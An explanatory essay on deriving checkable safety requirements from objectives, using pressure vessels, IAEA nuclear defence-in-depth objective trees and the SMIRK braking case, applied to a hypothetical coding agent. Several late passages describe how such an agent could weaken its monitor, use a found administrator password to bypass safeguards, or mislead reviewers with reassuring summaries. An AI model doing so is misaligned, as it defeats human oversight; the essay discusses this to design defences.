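# Deriving safety requirements for advanced AI systems from high-level objectives

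## From an objective to a requirement

A safety requirement is a checkable condition that a system, component, procedure or person must meet to prevent a stated harm. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors derive many of their requirements from objectives. An objective states an outcome to achieve or avoid, and engineers fix it before choosing any design. They then work down from it to conditions that an inspection or a test can confirm. Researchers are now trying to apply this procedure to advanced AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. This difference matters because the procedure depends heavily on knowing how a system can go wrong.

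### A vessel that must not burst

A pressure vessel is a closed tank for gas or liquid at high pressure. Large ones hold a great deal of energy, and the release when one fails can injure people and damage the plant around it, according to *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* (2020), a literature review from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The objective is simply that the vessel must not burst, with no reference to steel, valves or sensors. European law starts with an objective that is almost as general. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, pressure equipment must be safe and must meet essential requirements on design, manufacture and testing.

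The engineer then looks for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad surrounding conditions. Here it is pressure above the vessel's limit, which becomes an injury if the wall gives way while somebody stands near it. The limit needs a number. HSE estimates the burst pressure as the pressure at which the stress around the circumference of the wall reaches the tensile strength of the metal, and considers Barlow's formula accurate enough for the purpose:

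P = 2St / D

P is the burst pressure, S the tensile strength, t the wall thickness and D the outside diameter. A vessel one metre across with a 10-millimetre wall, made of steel with a strength of 400 megapascals (invented figures), would burst at about 8 megapascals, or 80 bar. HSE expects an intact vessel's burst pressure to be at least 2.35 times its maximum allowable working pressure, so a designer working to that minimum could allow about 34 bar in service.

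The next step is to define the safety function, a task that must get done for the objective to hold, whatever equipment does it. For the vessel, the task is to keep the pressure within the limit. A relief valve can do this, and so can a system that shuts off the inflow, so engineers state the function before they pick the equipment. They write requirements only after that. One is that the wall must withstand a stated pressure. Another is that the valve must let gas out at least as fast as the worst foreseen inflow brings it in.

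A layer is a safeguard meant to prevent harm when the others have failed. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of slides from a maker of industrial control equipment, shows the usual sequence of responses as a reading climbs. The ordinary control system keeps the reading in its normal range. If the reading passes an alarm level, an operator steps in. At a higher level, a separate safety system shuts the process down automatically. Above that, a mechanical device acts, and the drawing marks an explosion above the last level.

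Finally, the manufacturer tests the strength requirement by filling the vessel with water and raising the pressure to at least 30 per cent above the allowable maximum. For the invented vessel, that means 44 bar or more. If the wall holds, the manufacturer has evidence that the vessel meets one requirement relevant to the objective.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out the general form of this work in eight steps, drawn from their experience with critical systems such as flight controls. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system is to do, analyse the hazards and write the safety requirements. They validate those requirements by establishing that they deal with all the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. Finally, they assemble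 a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The steps loop, so an engineer who adds a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay has to go back and ask what happens when that system fails.

### Why a requirement must be checkable and traceable

"The vessel shall be safe" is useless as a requirement because no inspection could show that a vessel had violated it. If the requirement is instead "The vessel shall withstand 44 bar", a test can show that a vessel falls short, and someone then has to respond to the failure.

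A requirement must also be traceable, meaning that an engineer can follow it back to the hazard it addresses and from there to the objective. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) writes the link between requirement and hazard into law by making each essential requirement for pressure equipment compulsory only where the corresponding hazard exists. Without traceability, nobody can tell which requirements a change to the plant has made unnecessary, or which hazards have no requirement.

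The second case is the dangerous one. HSE commissioned its review because it knew that some vessels in Britain might face more pressure than their design codes allow. Designers had missed or dismissed a way for pressure to rise, or chemists had since learned more about the reaction inside, or somebody had altered the plant without working through the consequences. A relief valve in such a plant can pass every test and still be too small. Fire is worse because it can weaken the wall until the vessel fails at a pressure within its design limit. A requirement on pressure alone gives no protection against this.

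Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes verification as checking whether the builders built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. They attribute the accidents to failures of validation, in which the requirements did not cover the hazards. Their example is two fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. One worked example is limited support for such a broad claim, but the claim fits what HSE found about vessels.

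### Working up from observed faults

The alternative is to work bottom-up, which means waiting for failure modes to appear or searching for them, then patching each one. A failure mode is a particular way a component or safeguard stops doing its job.

Much of the work on making AI models safer has this form. In adversarial training, developers construct inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model to handle them properly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that this process never quite finishes because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, which leaves them playing "cat and mouse" with attackers. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize developers more harshly, arguing that those who respond to a risk by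 adjusting the model are relying on the component they have reason to doubt. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Bottom-up work is still useful because engineers can start without a theory of the system, and every patch addresses a fault that actually occurred, including faults that no analyst would have imagined. But it gives engineers no way to tell when to stop. A list of 60,000 patched attacks doesn't show how many remain or whether those could defeat the objective. In practice, good engineers combine bottom-up and top-down work, since they report faults found late in development to the people who keep the hazard list.

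Many of the safety frameworks published by AI companies contain if-then commitments, under which the company will add stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. These commitments derive a response from a danger, in a loose sense. But Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. The derivation therefore often starts without an acceptance criterion (the level of risk or the condition at which a system counts as safe enough), or with one stated only in words.

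### Layers, and who recommends them for AI

Defence in depth is the use of several successive layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. It is usually pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, a model that the psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990, according to *Patient safety in dentistry*. Each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm getting through when they line up. The model makes a strong case for adding layers as long as they are independent, meaning that the failure of one neither causes another to fail nor makes that more likely. A common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail from one shared cause, is like a hole through several slices at once. The model also emphasises chance over deliberate action, so it suits hospital errors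 better than an attacker searching for the holes.

Layering safeguards is now the standard advice for AI. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* recorded that developers were adopting it. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were treating it as the way to get stronger protection from safeguards that are each flawed, though they make no formal policy recommendations. They compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together greatly reduce infection. Some of the layers they have in mind are outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

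They also note that layering mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about harms from the wide adoption of AI across society, such as job losses. They add that evidence on how well the individual safeguards work across real uses is limited. Their definition of defence in depth also requires the layers to be independent, which somebody has to establish for each set of safeguards.

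Casper and Mindermann, writing for a meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, organise the whole field of technical safety research as defence in depth. Their layers are risk assessment, safe development, control of systems after deployment, and society's resilience when something goes wrong. Resilience became a separate heading in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention efforts were not enough. They also raise a difficulty for these layers. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

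The two documents should count as one large, broad body of expert opinion rather than two independent ones. Bengio chairs one and sits on the steering committee of the other, Casper and Mindermann contributed to both, and the Singapore text describes itself as a complement to the international report. Their agreement that layers help does not establish how good each layer has to be.

### An example: a coding agent inside the company that built it

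An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company has built an agent that writes software, and uses the agent to change the company's own code. The objective is that the agent's changes cause no serious harm outside the company's test systems. To prevent such harm, the company uses restricted permissions, automated monitoring and human review. These safeguards correspond closely to least privilege, runtime assurance and human oversight, three of the ten principles for managing agents that Casper and Mindermann list. The example is hypothetical, and a real developer would have more safeguards.

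The derivation runs as it did for the vessel. The hazard is a harmful change that is ready to run on a live system, and it leads to harm if customers depend on that system. The safety function is to keep harmful changes off live systems. A first attempt at requirements might look like this:

| Layer | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The agent's account cannot alter anything outside the test systems | Try to do so with the agent's own credentials; every attempt must fail |
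| Automated monitoring | A monitoring program examines each action before it takes effect and blocks harmful ones | Insert known harmful actions and count how many the program blocks |
| Human review | No change leaves the test systems until an engineer has read and approved it | Plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many the engineers reject |

The requirement on permissions can be checked in much the same way as the one on the vessel's wall. The company can list its live systems and test whether the agent can access each one. The requirement makes the agent less useful, because an agent confined to a test system cannot do jobs that need direct access to a live one.

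The other two requirements are weaker than they look. Harmfulness can't be measured directly, so each test covers only the harmful changes that the testers thought of. If a monitor blocks 95 out of 100 planted changes, we still don't know how well it would do on others. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring is least reliable against inputs designed to defeat it, and that human overseers tend to trust an AI system more than they should. An engineer who has approved 300 good changes in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

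### When nobody can list how the system fails

Designers of a pressure vessel work from a short list of ways pressure can rise, and even they miss some. For the most capable AI systems, such a list hardly exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for these systems, acknowledges that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two sources of the trouble. Engineers lack strong knowledge of how a learned system will operate in any particular instance, which makes the system hard to specify and verify. A general-purpose model is also used in many different applications, so its builders cannot describe the environment or analyse the hazards in advance, which undermines the first five of the eight steps. The first problem applies fully to the coding agent, but the second largely does not, since the company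 knows where the agent works and what it can touch.

Experts disagree about whether engineers can still write useful requirements when they cannot list the failure modes those requirements should cover. Nuclear engineers would still derive requirements level by level, through five levels of defence, each meant to handle the failure of the one before. Specialists in critical software ask whether the requirement should apply to the learned component itself, within a stated operating domain (the uses and conditions the safety claim covers), or to a guard, a simpler component that checks or limits what the AI system does and that engineers can verify separately. Risk analysts would start with a tolerable frequency of harm and divide it among the layers, giving each a maximum probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Others would derive limits on control instead of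 layers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) takes this approach and offers a structured way to find hazards, whereas developers' own frameworks mention only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. The last group distrusts any list drawn up beforehand and would base requirements on tests and experience in deployment.

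## Deriving requirements level by level, as nuclear engineers do

Nuclear engineers start with the objective of protecting people and the environment from radiation. Because they expect to overlook some of the ways a reactor can fail, they divide the protection into successive levels, plan each level for the case where the one before it has failed, and work out what each level needs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for nuclear power. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) explains how to check a plant against this scheme and replaces a 2005 guide. The 2024 recommendations are expert opinion and do not represent a consensus of the agency's member states.

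### The five levels

A power reactor holds its radioactive material behind a series of physical barriers. In the plants the guide covers, these are the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the sealed circuit that carries the coolant, and the containment building. The five levels protect these barriers and limit the harm if the barriers fail.

| Level | Objective | Means in the design | Means in operation |
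|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Robust design, high-quality construction, monitoring and control systems | Operating limits and normal procedures |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Systems that limit the reactor's behaviour, and other surveillance equipment | Procedures for abnormal operation or emergencies |
| 3 | Control accidents and prevent the core from melting | Safety systems, with extra features for accidents beyond the design basis | Emergency operating procedures |
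| 4 | Limit the consequences of a severe accident | Features for dealing with a melting core, and a technical support centre | Guidelines for managing severe accidents |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Emergency facilities on and off the site | Emergency plans on and off the site |

The design basis is the set of accidents that engineers designed the safety systems to handle. Under an alternative numbering, Level 4 begins as soon as an accident exceeds the design basis, even if the core has not melted.

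Suppose a pump that circulates the cooling water starts to slow down. Good design and maintenance should have prevented this at Level 1. At Level 2, the control system detects the falling flow and reduces the reactor's power. If the fuel still gets too hot, the safety systems at Level 3 shut the reactor down and supply emergency cooling. If those fail and the core melts, staff at Level 4 try to cool the molten material and keep the containment building intact. Level 5 is the emergency response to any radioactive material that escapes. The organization running the plant only partly controls this response, because public authorities carry out much of it outside the site.

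### Working down one branch of a tree

An objective tree is a diagram that connects a level's objective to the practical measures that serve it. The IAEA illustrates it with a fault in a pressurised water reactor in which a control rod is withdrawn when it should have stayed in place. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction speeds up when one comes out.

The level and its objective are at the top of the tree. This fault matters at Levels 1 to 3, and this example starts with Level 2, whose objective is to control abnormal operation and detect failures. The barriers that the level must protect come next. At Level 2, the fuel material, the cladding and the coolant circuit must all stay intact.

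The safety functions come below the barriers. The IAEA requires every nuclear power plant to perform three fundamental safety functions: controlling reactivity, removing heat from the reactor and the stored fuel, and confining radioactive material. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away, and it is positive when the reaction grows. The agency divides the three functions into 21 narrower ones: four for reactivity, six for heat, eight for confinement, and three that support the rest. The function in this branch is to prevent unacceptable changes in reactivity.

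A challenge is a general process or circumstance that could interfere with a safety function. The challenge in this branch is the insertion of positive reactivity.

Each challenge can arise through several more specific mechanisms. The IAEA names seven here. A control rod can shoot out of the core, withdraw without a proper command, or drop or sit out of line. Operators can start a coolant loop by mistake or load fuel incorrectly. Deposits that absorb neutrons can come loose inside the core. Somebody can also accidentally dilute the boron in the coolant, another neutron absorber.

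At the bottom of the tree are the provisions, the measures that prevent a mechanism or soften its effects. The IAEA lists eight for an unwanted rod withdrawal:

| Provision | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Design margins that reduce the need for automatic control | The control system moves the rods less often |
| Operating with most of the rods out of the core | Few rods remain that could come out |
| Monitoring of rod position | Operators can see that a rod has moved |
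| A limit on withdrawal speed | Reactivity rises more slowly |
| A limit on the worth of each rod group | Each group can add only so much reactivity |
| Negative feedback | The chain reaction weakens as the reactor heats up |
| A fast and reliable shutdown system | The chain reaction stops |
| Early detection of added reactivity | The other measures have more time to work |

A provision is not yet a checkable requirement, because "limited speed" has no number. The tree doesn't supply one, so engineers get it from a separate analysis of the reactor. Suppose a group of rods adds at most w units of reactivity for every centimetre it moves, and the analysis shows that the shutdown system can cope with r units per second. The highest acceptable speed v is then:

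v = r / w

If r is 12 units per second and w is 10 units per centimetre (both invented values), the requirement becomes "The drive shall not withdraw the group faster than 1.2 centimetres per second". A test can show whether the drive complies. A group with half the worth could safely move twice as fast, so it makes sense to judge the provisions for a mechanism together, as the IAEA advises.

### Coping with incomplete knowledge

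This approach is attractive for an unfamiliar technology because it does not require a complete list of causes. According to the IAEA, the margins in defence in depth compensate for equipment failure, human error and incomplete knowledge of how accidents begin and develop. Level 2 must detect abnormal conditions and bring them under control, whether Level 1 failed because its provisions did not work or because engineers never considered the failure mechanism.

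In the control-rod branch, the first five provisions in the table deal only with the rods, while the last three help against an unwanted rise in reactivity from any cause. Diluting the boron speeds up the chain reaction, as withdrawing a rod does, and a shutdown system that responds to rising power will act in both cases. An engineer can therefore write a useful requirement for the shutdown system before identifying every mechanism that could raise reactivity.

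The argument works only if the unforeseen cause produces a condition that the instruments can detect. Detection is easier in a reactor because most threats to the fuel show up as too much power or too little cooling. The cause must also leave the later levels in working order. The IAEA accepts that the levels cannot be fully independent, because they share some equipment, depend on people, and may face the same external hazards.

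Nuclear engineers also treat surprise as a hazard. *Updating the Method of Objective Trees for Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Misak, 2018), which presented an earlier version of the revised method, includes a tree on proven technology that lists unanticipated failure modes as a mechanism. Its provisions include preferring equipment that fails predictably and designs that fail safe, and using new technologies only after research and appropriate testing. Much of this amounts to avoiding unfamiliar equipment, which is sensible for a reactor builder. But a company whose product is a new AI model can test the model, not choose one with a long operating record.

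### What the tree checks and what it leaves out

After experts build a tree from the top down, plant staff use it from the bottom up. A reviewer starts with the provisions, judges how well the plant has implemented each one, and decides whether together they prevent the mechanism, and then whether the challenge can still affect the safety function. A plant may lack a provision if the reviewer can justify the gap, for example because another provision serves the same purpose.

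Reviewers can use the resulting trees to check whether the provisions are comprehensive. The IAEA publishes 62 trees, which cover 53 safety principles, from the choice of site to emergency plans. A reviewer who works through all of them is unlikely to forget a whole category of protection, such as training or safety culture, which a review of equipment alone would miss. The principles also show where one weakness could affect several levels. Twenty-six of them apply to all of Levels 1 to 4, including quality in manufacture and construction, so poor workmanship could weaken all four levels at once.

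In its deterministic form, the method considers neither how likely a mechanism is to occur nor how likely a provision is to work. Two branches with eight provisions each can look equally well protected, even if one mechanism occurs every year and the other once in a million years. Engineers therefore use the trees alongside probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the likelihood of accidents. The method also has no rule for ranking provisions or deciding how many are enough, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same plant.

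Adding provisions can create weaknesses that the trees don't show, because new equipment makes a plant more complicated and can fail in new ways. Misak recommends a probabilistic study to find these weaknesses.

The IAEA considers this the only practical method known for such a comprehensive review, and reports that it helps users find missing or weak provisions. But the IAEA published the method, and its view relies on users' experience rather than a trial against other methods, so it is modest evidence that the trees cover what matters.

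### What changed between 2005 and 2024

The IAEA revised the method because international safety requirements had become stricter, particularly after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and because experience had shown how to make the trees easier to use. Misak kept the structure, a chain from objectives down to provisions, and found the original 21 safety functions adequate. The changes were to the lists of challenges, mechanisms and provisions.

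The tree for external hazards such as floods and earthquakes shows the change most clearly. In the 2005 version it belonged to Level 1, the prevention of abnormal operation, but the updated tree applies to Levels 1 to 4. It also adds a category for equipment ultimately needed to prevent an early or large release. This equipment must have margins to withstand hazards worse than those expected at the site. Misak also merged overlapping trees, combining three on radiological impact into one. The IAEA also changed the levels to which 15 of the safety principles apply.

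The method's structure still held after a major accident, which counts in its favour. But the lists needed revision, and some of the missing knowledge came from the accident itself. A tree can organise what engineers know about mechanisms and prompt them to look harder for others, but it can't guarantee that they find them all.

### Requirements for reactors that did not exist yet

Most rules for designing and licensing reactors were written with large water-cooled plants in mind. In 2007, there were no accepted rules for new designs that were very different from those plants. The IAEA's *Proposal for a Technology-Neutral Safety Approach for New Reactor Designs* (2007) attempted to derive such rules from general principles. It is a useful precedent for AI because its contributors had to write requirements without long experience of the technology.

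The proposal has three main elements, which it calls pillars. The fundamental safety functions would stay as they were. Defence in depth would remain too, with more independence between the levels, more reliance on safety features that need no active equipment, and a numerical target for each level. The largest change was to replace the qualitative safety objective with quantitative goals. For every size of consequence c, the goals would set a maximum frequency G(c), and designers would have to show that

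F(c) ≤ G(c)

F(c) is the frequency of events with consequences worse than c. The goals might allow a minor release once in a thousand years and a major one only once in ten million years (these figures are also invented). The IAEA recommended goals of this form but did not set any.

Designers would draw the tree early, while they could still change the design. Some of the resulting requirements would apply to every reactor, and others only to designs with a particular feature or material that could start an accident. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium, for instance, needs fire requirements because hot sodium burns in air. After adding protective features, the designers would ask what happens when those features fail, and compare the resulting plant states with the goals. If the design missed a goal, they would change it and repeat the analysis. They would screen out plant states unlikely enough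 to ignore, so that the analysis could end.

The proposal called for research in test facilities, and possibly pilot plants, so that engineers would know a new design as well as they knew existing plants. The tree would help show which research was necessary, but the designers would still have to do it before anybody could rely on their safety claims.

A group of experts from a few interested countries prepared the proposal, without a broad consensus behind it. They hoped it would contribute to a review of the IAEA's design requirements and might eventually lead to an agreed set of new ones. Two later documents point to limited uptake, although national regulators may have borrowed from the proposal in ways these documents would not show. In 2018, Misak still described using objective trees for innovative reactors as something for the future. The IAEA's 2024 guide suggests adapting the method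 to small modular reactors, but it sets no numerical targets and omits the 2007 proposal from its main list of references.

The precedent also has a limit that matters for AI. The experts in 2007 did not know what the new reactors would look like, but they knew that any fission reactor would contain radioactive material, produce heat and need its chain reaction controlled. So they could keep the three safety functions and change the rest.

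Fusion is a harder case because radiation may be only a small part of a facility's overall risk. When the main hazards aren't radiological, engineers have to look outside the nuclear industry for some of their requirements. In *The Development of a Hybrid Nuclear Requirements Hierarchy (HNRH)*, Owen (2025) compared how nuclear and non-nuclear industries approach design safety, used the comparison to build a hierarchy of requirements, and applied that hierarchy to a fusion facility with no specific design.

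### Why an early AI proposal did not copy the levels

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) considers whether nuclear defence in depth could guide companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It finds the general principles useful, which are that layers should be independent, diverse in design and backed by spares, but concludes that the nuclear scheme is "not a good model to copy directly for frontier AI".

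One of their reasons is that AI systems are software, which makes it harder to estimate how often a safeguard will fail and makes spare copies less useful. The difficulty with estimates is a serious problem for probabilistic analysis but less of a problem for the objective tree, which uses no probabilities.

Their other main reason does affect the tree. Nuclear plants follow a few well-understood designs, and a reactor accident usually progresses from a melting core to the spread of radioactive material. The five levels correspond to stages of that progression. AI systems have many designs and can cause harm by many routes, so there is no single sequence of events on which to base the levels. Ee and colleagues also mention that operators can return a nuclear plant to a safe state by shutting it down.

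They turned to cybersecurity instead, where systems change quickly and attackers search for weaknesses. They proposed three complementary ways to organise safeguards. A developer can list the essential safety activities and the outcome each should achieve, assign safeguards to each stage of a model's development and use, or catalogue attackers' methods and prepare defences against them. They recommended starting with the list of activities because it was the most detailed of the three at the time. They also thought it helps against threats nobody has seen before, which is close to the nuclear argument for safety functions. But they conceded that it can be difficult to set priorities with such a list or to tell how many threats it covers.

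They tried the approach on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The gaps they found included pre-release reviews based on risk assessment results, and monitoring and incident response after release. In nuclear terms, the commitments were weak at the later levels, where engineers plan for what happens if prevention fails.

Their case for layers begins with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two, but the last one held. The example supports using many layers, but it also shows that one accident can remove three of them.

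Since then, the field has adopted the idea of layering more readily than the detailed derivation of requirements. Casper and Mindermann's four headings run from risk assessment to society's resilience, much as the nuclear levels run from prevention to emergency response. But these headings organise a research programme, and an engineer could not use them to work out which requirements a particular AI system must meet.

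### A small tree for the coding agent

The objection about varied routes to harm is weaker for one AI system in one known setting. The coding agent described earlier, whose changes must cause no serious harm outside the company's test systems, is such a case. A harmful change does have a typical path here. The agent writes it, the change leaves the test systems, it runs on a live system, and customers suffer. This gives five levels, with invented figures in the provisions:

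| Level | Objective | Mechanism | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent harmful changes in ordinary work | The agent misreads a vague task | Each task names the files that the agent may change |
| 2 | Detect and stop a harmful action | The agent starts to delete a check that protects customer data | The monitor blocks the action and pauses the agent |
| 3 | Keep a finished harmful change off live systems | The monitor misses the change | The agent's account cannot alter live systems, and only an engineer can release a change |
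| 4 | Limit the damage from a harmful change on a live system | The change reaches every customer at once | New changes run on 1 per cent of servers first, and staff can reverse them within ten minutes |
| 5 | Reduce the harm to people outside the company | Customers keep relying on corrupted data | Staff can warn customers within an hour and restore data from a copy that the agent cannot alter |

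Even a tree this small is useful because it exposes a gap in the company's original safeguards. Those were restricted permissions, monitoring and human review, which all belong to Levels 2 and 3, and they did nothing about a harmful change that had already gone live. The company can test the new provisions by rehearsing a reversal and timing it.

The nuclear argument about incomplete knowledge also partly applies to AI. Staff can reverse a harmful change without having predicted whether a programming error, a misunderstanding or sabotage would cause it. But they must notice the harm, and it must be reversible. If the change has published customers' private data, restoring the old code will not make the data private again.

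The analogy is imperfect because the agent has no physical barriers around it. Metal cladding physically contains fuel, whereas the boundary around the test systems consists of software settings that a person or a program can change. Radioactive material also has to get past the barriers in turn, unless there is a route around them. Nuclear engineers look for such routes, and the IAEA gives the example of coolant leaking out through a connected system. A plant has a limited number of pipes to check, but nobody can inspect every file for every secret that might be useful to an agent. An agent that finds an administrator's password in an old file may get past Levels 2 and 3 in one step.

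There is no agreed set of safety functions for AI systems either, whereas a reactor's follow from physics. For the coding agent, the function at the first three levels is to keep harmful changes off live systems, although no instrument can measure how harmful a change is. Levels 4 and 5 need other functions, such as restoring a known good state and keeping customers informed. Another engineer might add keeping passwords secret or preserving a reliable record of the agent's actions. These all seem reasonable, but without an equivalent of reactor physics, engineers can't tell when the list is complete.

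The agent can also alter its own safeguards. A reactor can damage its shutdown system by overheating, but it can't rewrite the system's instructions. The IAEA includes malevolent human action in a tree on physical protection, so the method can cover intelligent opponents, but there the threat comes from people, not from the process that the plant controls. A coding agent might weaken the monitor because the monitor obstructs its goal, or simply because it is fixing a test failure caused by the monitor's code.

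The company can add a requirement that the agent's account be unable to alter the monitor, the approval tool, the system for reversing changes or the backup copy. Testers can check this with the agent's own credentials, as they would for any other permission. Indirect influence is harder to rule out. The agent may write shared code that the monitor later uses, or a reassuring summary that the reviewing engineer reads instead of the change itself.

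## Placing requirements on a learned component or on a guard around it

Preventing every harmful change by a coding agent is very broad, so engineers who specialise in dependable software would narrow the task before writing requirements. They fix the operating domain, so they know roughly what the system will encounter, and then place each requirement on something they can verify. That can be the learned component itself, whose errors on test data they can count, or a guard around it. Both options are easiest to understand with the example of a car that has to brake for pedestrians.

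### From a road to a set of images

Requirements on a learned component also have to cover its training examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for doing this for a single component. The method takes the safety requirements for the whole system as an input, including the acceptable level of risk, so any mistake in them carries over to the component's requirements.

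In the first stage, engineers allocate part of a system requirement to the component, without mentioning learning technology. In the York example, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify and correctly locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing. Engineers can set a less demanding requirement if conventional equipment does part of the same job or a person can step in, though they should allow for the risk that people will trust the automation too much.

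The second stage turns this into conditions on the component's output. "Identify" now means drawing a box around each person in the image, with each box at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest that would fit. Performance requirements set numerical targets, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements specify the conditions under which the component must maintain that performance, such as a stated range of lighting or any pose the person might take. The performance measures should reflect how harmful each error is. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

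The third stage sets requirements on the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The images should come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be, and should cover all the lighting conditions in the operating domain. The quality of the data can matter as much as the design of the model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. They also cite an eye-disease model that made 30 per cent fewer errors once specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

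In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models and compare them on internal test data. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on verification data that the developers have never seen, because developers who had seen the images might tune the model to them. In the last stage, engineers install the component in the full system and test it again. A failure at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one, including the requirements stage.

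### SMIRK, a derivation with its numbers

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone but its authors. They chose a very small operating domain: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

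The system requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers the hazard of missing a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The "only if" covers ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

Radar supplies the time to collision, T:

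T = d / v

Here d is the distance to the object and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. When T falls below four seconds, a neural network classifies the object in the camera image as a pedestrian or not. A vehicle moving at 70 km/h towards a person standing still covers about 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the performance requirements apply within 80 metres.

A second network checks whether the object looks like anything in the training data. It compresses the relevant part of the image and tries to rebuild it, which it does badly for unfamiliar things. SMIRK rejects the object if the average squared difference between the original values x and the rebuilt values y is too large:

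(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² > 0.004

The purpose is to stop the car from braking for cones and boxes that the first network mistakes for people. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 new images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the familiarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
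| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. The familiarity check, a safeguard against ghost braking, cut these by a factor of 14 but made the other hazard worse, multiplying the misses at close range by about 18. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved one figure, a male road worker. The developers had trained both networks on three other figures, two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so the check probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar.

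The last row contains a mistake. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3 per cent and reported that SMIRK had passed. SMIRK would fail the requirement as written. Traceability should catch this kind of discrepancy between documents, and the mistake is visible only because the team published everything.

They also ran 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the road worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, which is some reassurance about the misses in single images. It avoided a collision in 23 of the drives. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. The component had met its requirement by recognising the pedestrian promptly, but the car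 had no room left to stop.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent threshold from an example in the York guidance, then confirmed by experiment that it worked for SMIRK. The requirement traces back to the right hazard, but no calculation links the threshold to a tolerable number of deaths. This is forgivable for a demonstrator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, but a carmaker would have to derive the threshold.

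### Why an error rate stands in for a specification

Nobody can specify for every possible image whether it contains a pedestrian, the way a designer can specify for every pressure whether a relief valve should be open. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that engineers can write for it. They doubt that anyone can write a credible, let alone complete, set of requirements for an open environment. Engineers therefore use training images to define "pedestrian" by example, and they use an error rate measured on other images in place of a specification.

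The choice of measure already matters. SMIRK's testers compared the box that the network drew with the correct box, using the ratio

R = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover

and counted a detection as false if R was below 0.5. Most of the false detections that survived the familiarity check were distant children whose boxes fitted badly. Braking for a child is the right thing to do, so these errors were not ghost braking at all.

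An error rate also describes the test images as much as the component. Suppose that group k makes up a share wₖ of the pedestrians, and that the component misses a fraction mₖ of that group. The overall miss rate M is:

M = Σ wₖmₖ

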